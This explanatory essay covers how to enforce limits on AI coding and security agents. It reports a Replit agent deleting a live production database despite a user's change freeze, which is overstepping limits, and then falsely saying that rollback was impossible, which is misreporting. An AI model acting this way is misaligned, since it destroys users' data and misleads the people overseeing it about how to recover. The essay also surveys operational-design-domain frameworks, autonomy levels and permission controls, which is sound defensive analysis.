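### A freeze that was only an instruction

Reversible changes protect users even when nobody notices a mistake in time to prevent it. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so the shop's developer can undo a bad edit in minutes. Deleted data is harder to recover. If the last backup ran at 3 a.m. and the agent deletes the accounts at 11 a.m., restoring the backup can lose eight hours of orders unless the shop also logs each change. The developer cannot use a backup to recall emails the agent has already sent to customers.

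In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes set by its user. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, described the incident in public posts as it happened.

Lemkin had told the agent repeatedly not to change anything without his permission, but this freeze was only an instruction to the model. Nothing outside the model prevented it from running a destructive command on the live data. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) states that "prompts are not enforceable constraints". The freeze was a soft constraint, in the terms the NTSB used for Tesla's Autopilot. Software could have enforced it by removing the agent's write access to the database until Lemkin ended the freeze.

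The agent had told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. A user who believed the agent might have given up, so people need recovery instructions that don't come from the agent that caused the damage. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, so the agent's explanation of why it deleted the database is also poor evidence.

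Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development and production databases. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. The separation is the stronger measure, because it works even if the agent ignores the user's instructions.

### An operational design domain for agents

Replit's separation of databases is one limit, but some researchers want developers to write down a full set of limits for general AI systems, as companies do for automated vehicles. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general model for every conceivable task. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general.

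Khlaaf's version of an operational design domain has five main categories: the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at risk. Assessors go through the combinations and record the hazards they find, and they do a separate assessment for each intended use. For the shop, they might record the hazard that the agent deletes valid accounts, listing customers as the people affected and their data as the asset.

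Each hazard then gets a rating based on its severity and likelihood. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate likelihood, which is a large gap for agents because their sequences of actions vary so much. A company can use the method to find which limits it needs, but the method doesn't enforce them.

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, come closer to enforcement. Their proposal is for agents that defend computer networks against attacks, and it defines the domain by assets, times, sensitivity of data and permitted actions. An action is allowed only if the combination of all four is in the authorised set. Adapted to the shop's coding agent, the domain might look like this:

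| Dimension | Allowed without approval | Not allowed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Test copy of the website and database | Live website and database |
| Times | Normal working hours | Declared freezes and maintenance |
| Data | Product descriptions | Customers' names and addresses |
| Actions | Read, edit code, run tests | Delete records, send messages |

The Replit deletion would have violated at least three of these limits. A time-based rule would have worked only if someone had entered the freeze in a form the software could check.

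SecODD also varies the agent's authority. In the lowest state, the agent proposes and a person decides. In the next, the agent may act by itself if someone can undo the action within a set time. High-impact actions need authorisation in advance and review afterwards, and the last state halts the agent. An organisation has to rehearse its rollbacks, and the agent loses authority if a rehearsal fails. Kang and colleagues want companies to use their logs to estimate the probability that a qualified person could override the agent in time, which is better than assuming someone can because a stop button exists.

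They tested the framework on two hypothetical failures. In the first, a defence agent sees a server renaming files in bulk, takes this for an attack and disconnects the server. The company had approved the renaming as part of a data migration, but nobody had included the migration in the declared domain. In the second, maintenance disturbs a clock and login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and locks out the whole organisation.

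Both agents misread the situation because they lacked a fact that people in the organisation knew. Kang and colleagues would have the first agent go back to proposing actions whenever information about planned changes is missing or out of date. This is a good default, since missing information then reduces the agent's authority. But the software has to detect that information is missing. It can check whether the maintenance calendar is up to date, but not whether an employee forgot to add the migration.

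Tools, data and permissions are easier to specify, because software can check them before each action. A company can also limit quantities. If the shop capped deletions at ten records per task, a mistaken clean-up would delete ten accounts instead of 400. Dai and colleagues would give an agent more autonomy only where there is a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance and a named person to escalate to. In the shop, these could be the number of changed records, an automatic pause and the developer on call.

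Permissions granted separately can cause harm in combination. An agent that may read customer records and may also publish code could publish the records along with the code. A rule to prevent this has to track the data from one action to the next. Claude Code's classifier does some of this by checking whether the destination of an upload is public, private or trusted.

Goals are much harder to put in a table. A car can compare its position with a map of permitted roads, but there is no similar record of what a developer meant. The agent might work only on the test copy, stay within every limit and write a program that merges accounts with the same email address. If the tests pass and the developer releases the program, couples who share an email address lose their separate order histories. "Duplicate" could mean the same email address or the same person, and the developer may not have noticed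 the difference when she wrote the request.

Context is difficult for the same reason. The shop's accountant may need old accounts for a tax audit that nobody has mentioned to the agent. The shop could add a rule against deleting accounts during audits, but only if someone thinks of audits first. For goals and context, the shop still needs someone who knows the business to review a few important changes, ideally with examples of the accounts that would be merged.

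None of these proposals is supported by evidence from deployment. Khlaaf offers a method and sample entries, the framework by Dai and colleagues is conceptual, and Kang and colleagues describe their pass and fail results as illustrative. It is therefore unknown whether a declared domain would prevent more harm than Claude Code's classifier, or how much legitimate work it would block. A company could find out by running the limits in the background for a few weeks and recording which actions they would have stopped and which they would have allowed. Developers could then judge a sample of each without knowing which was which.
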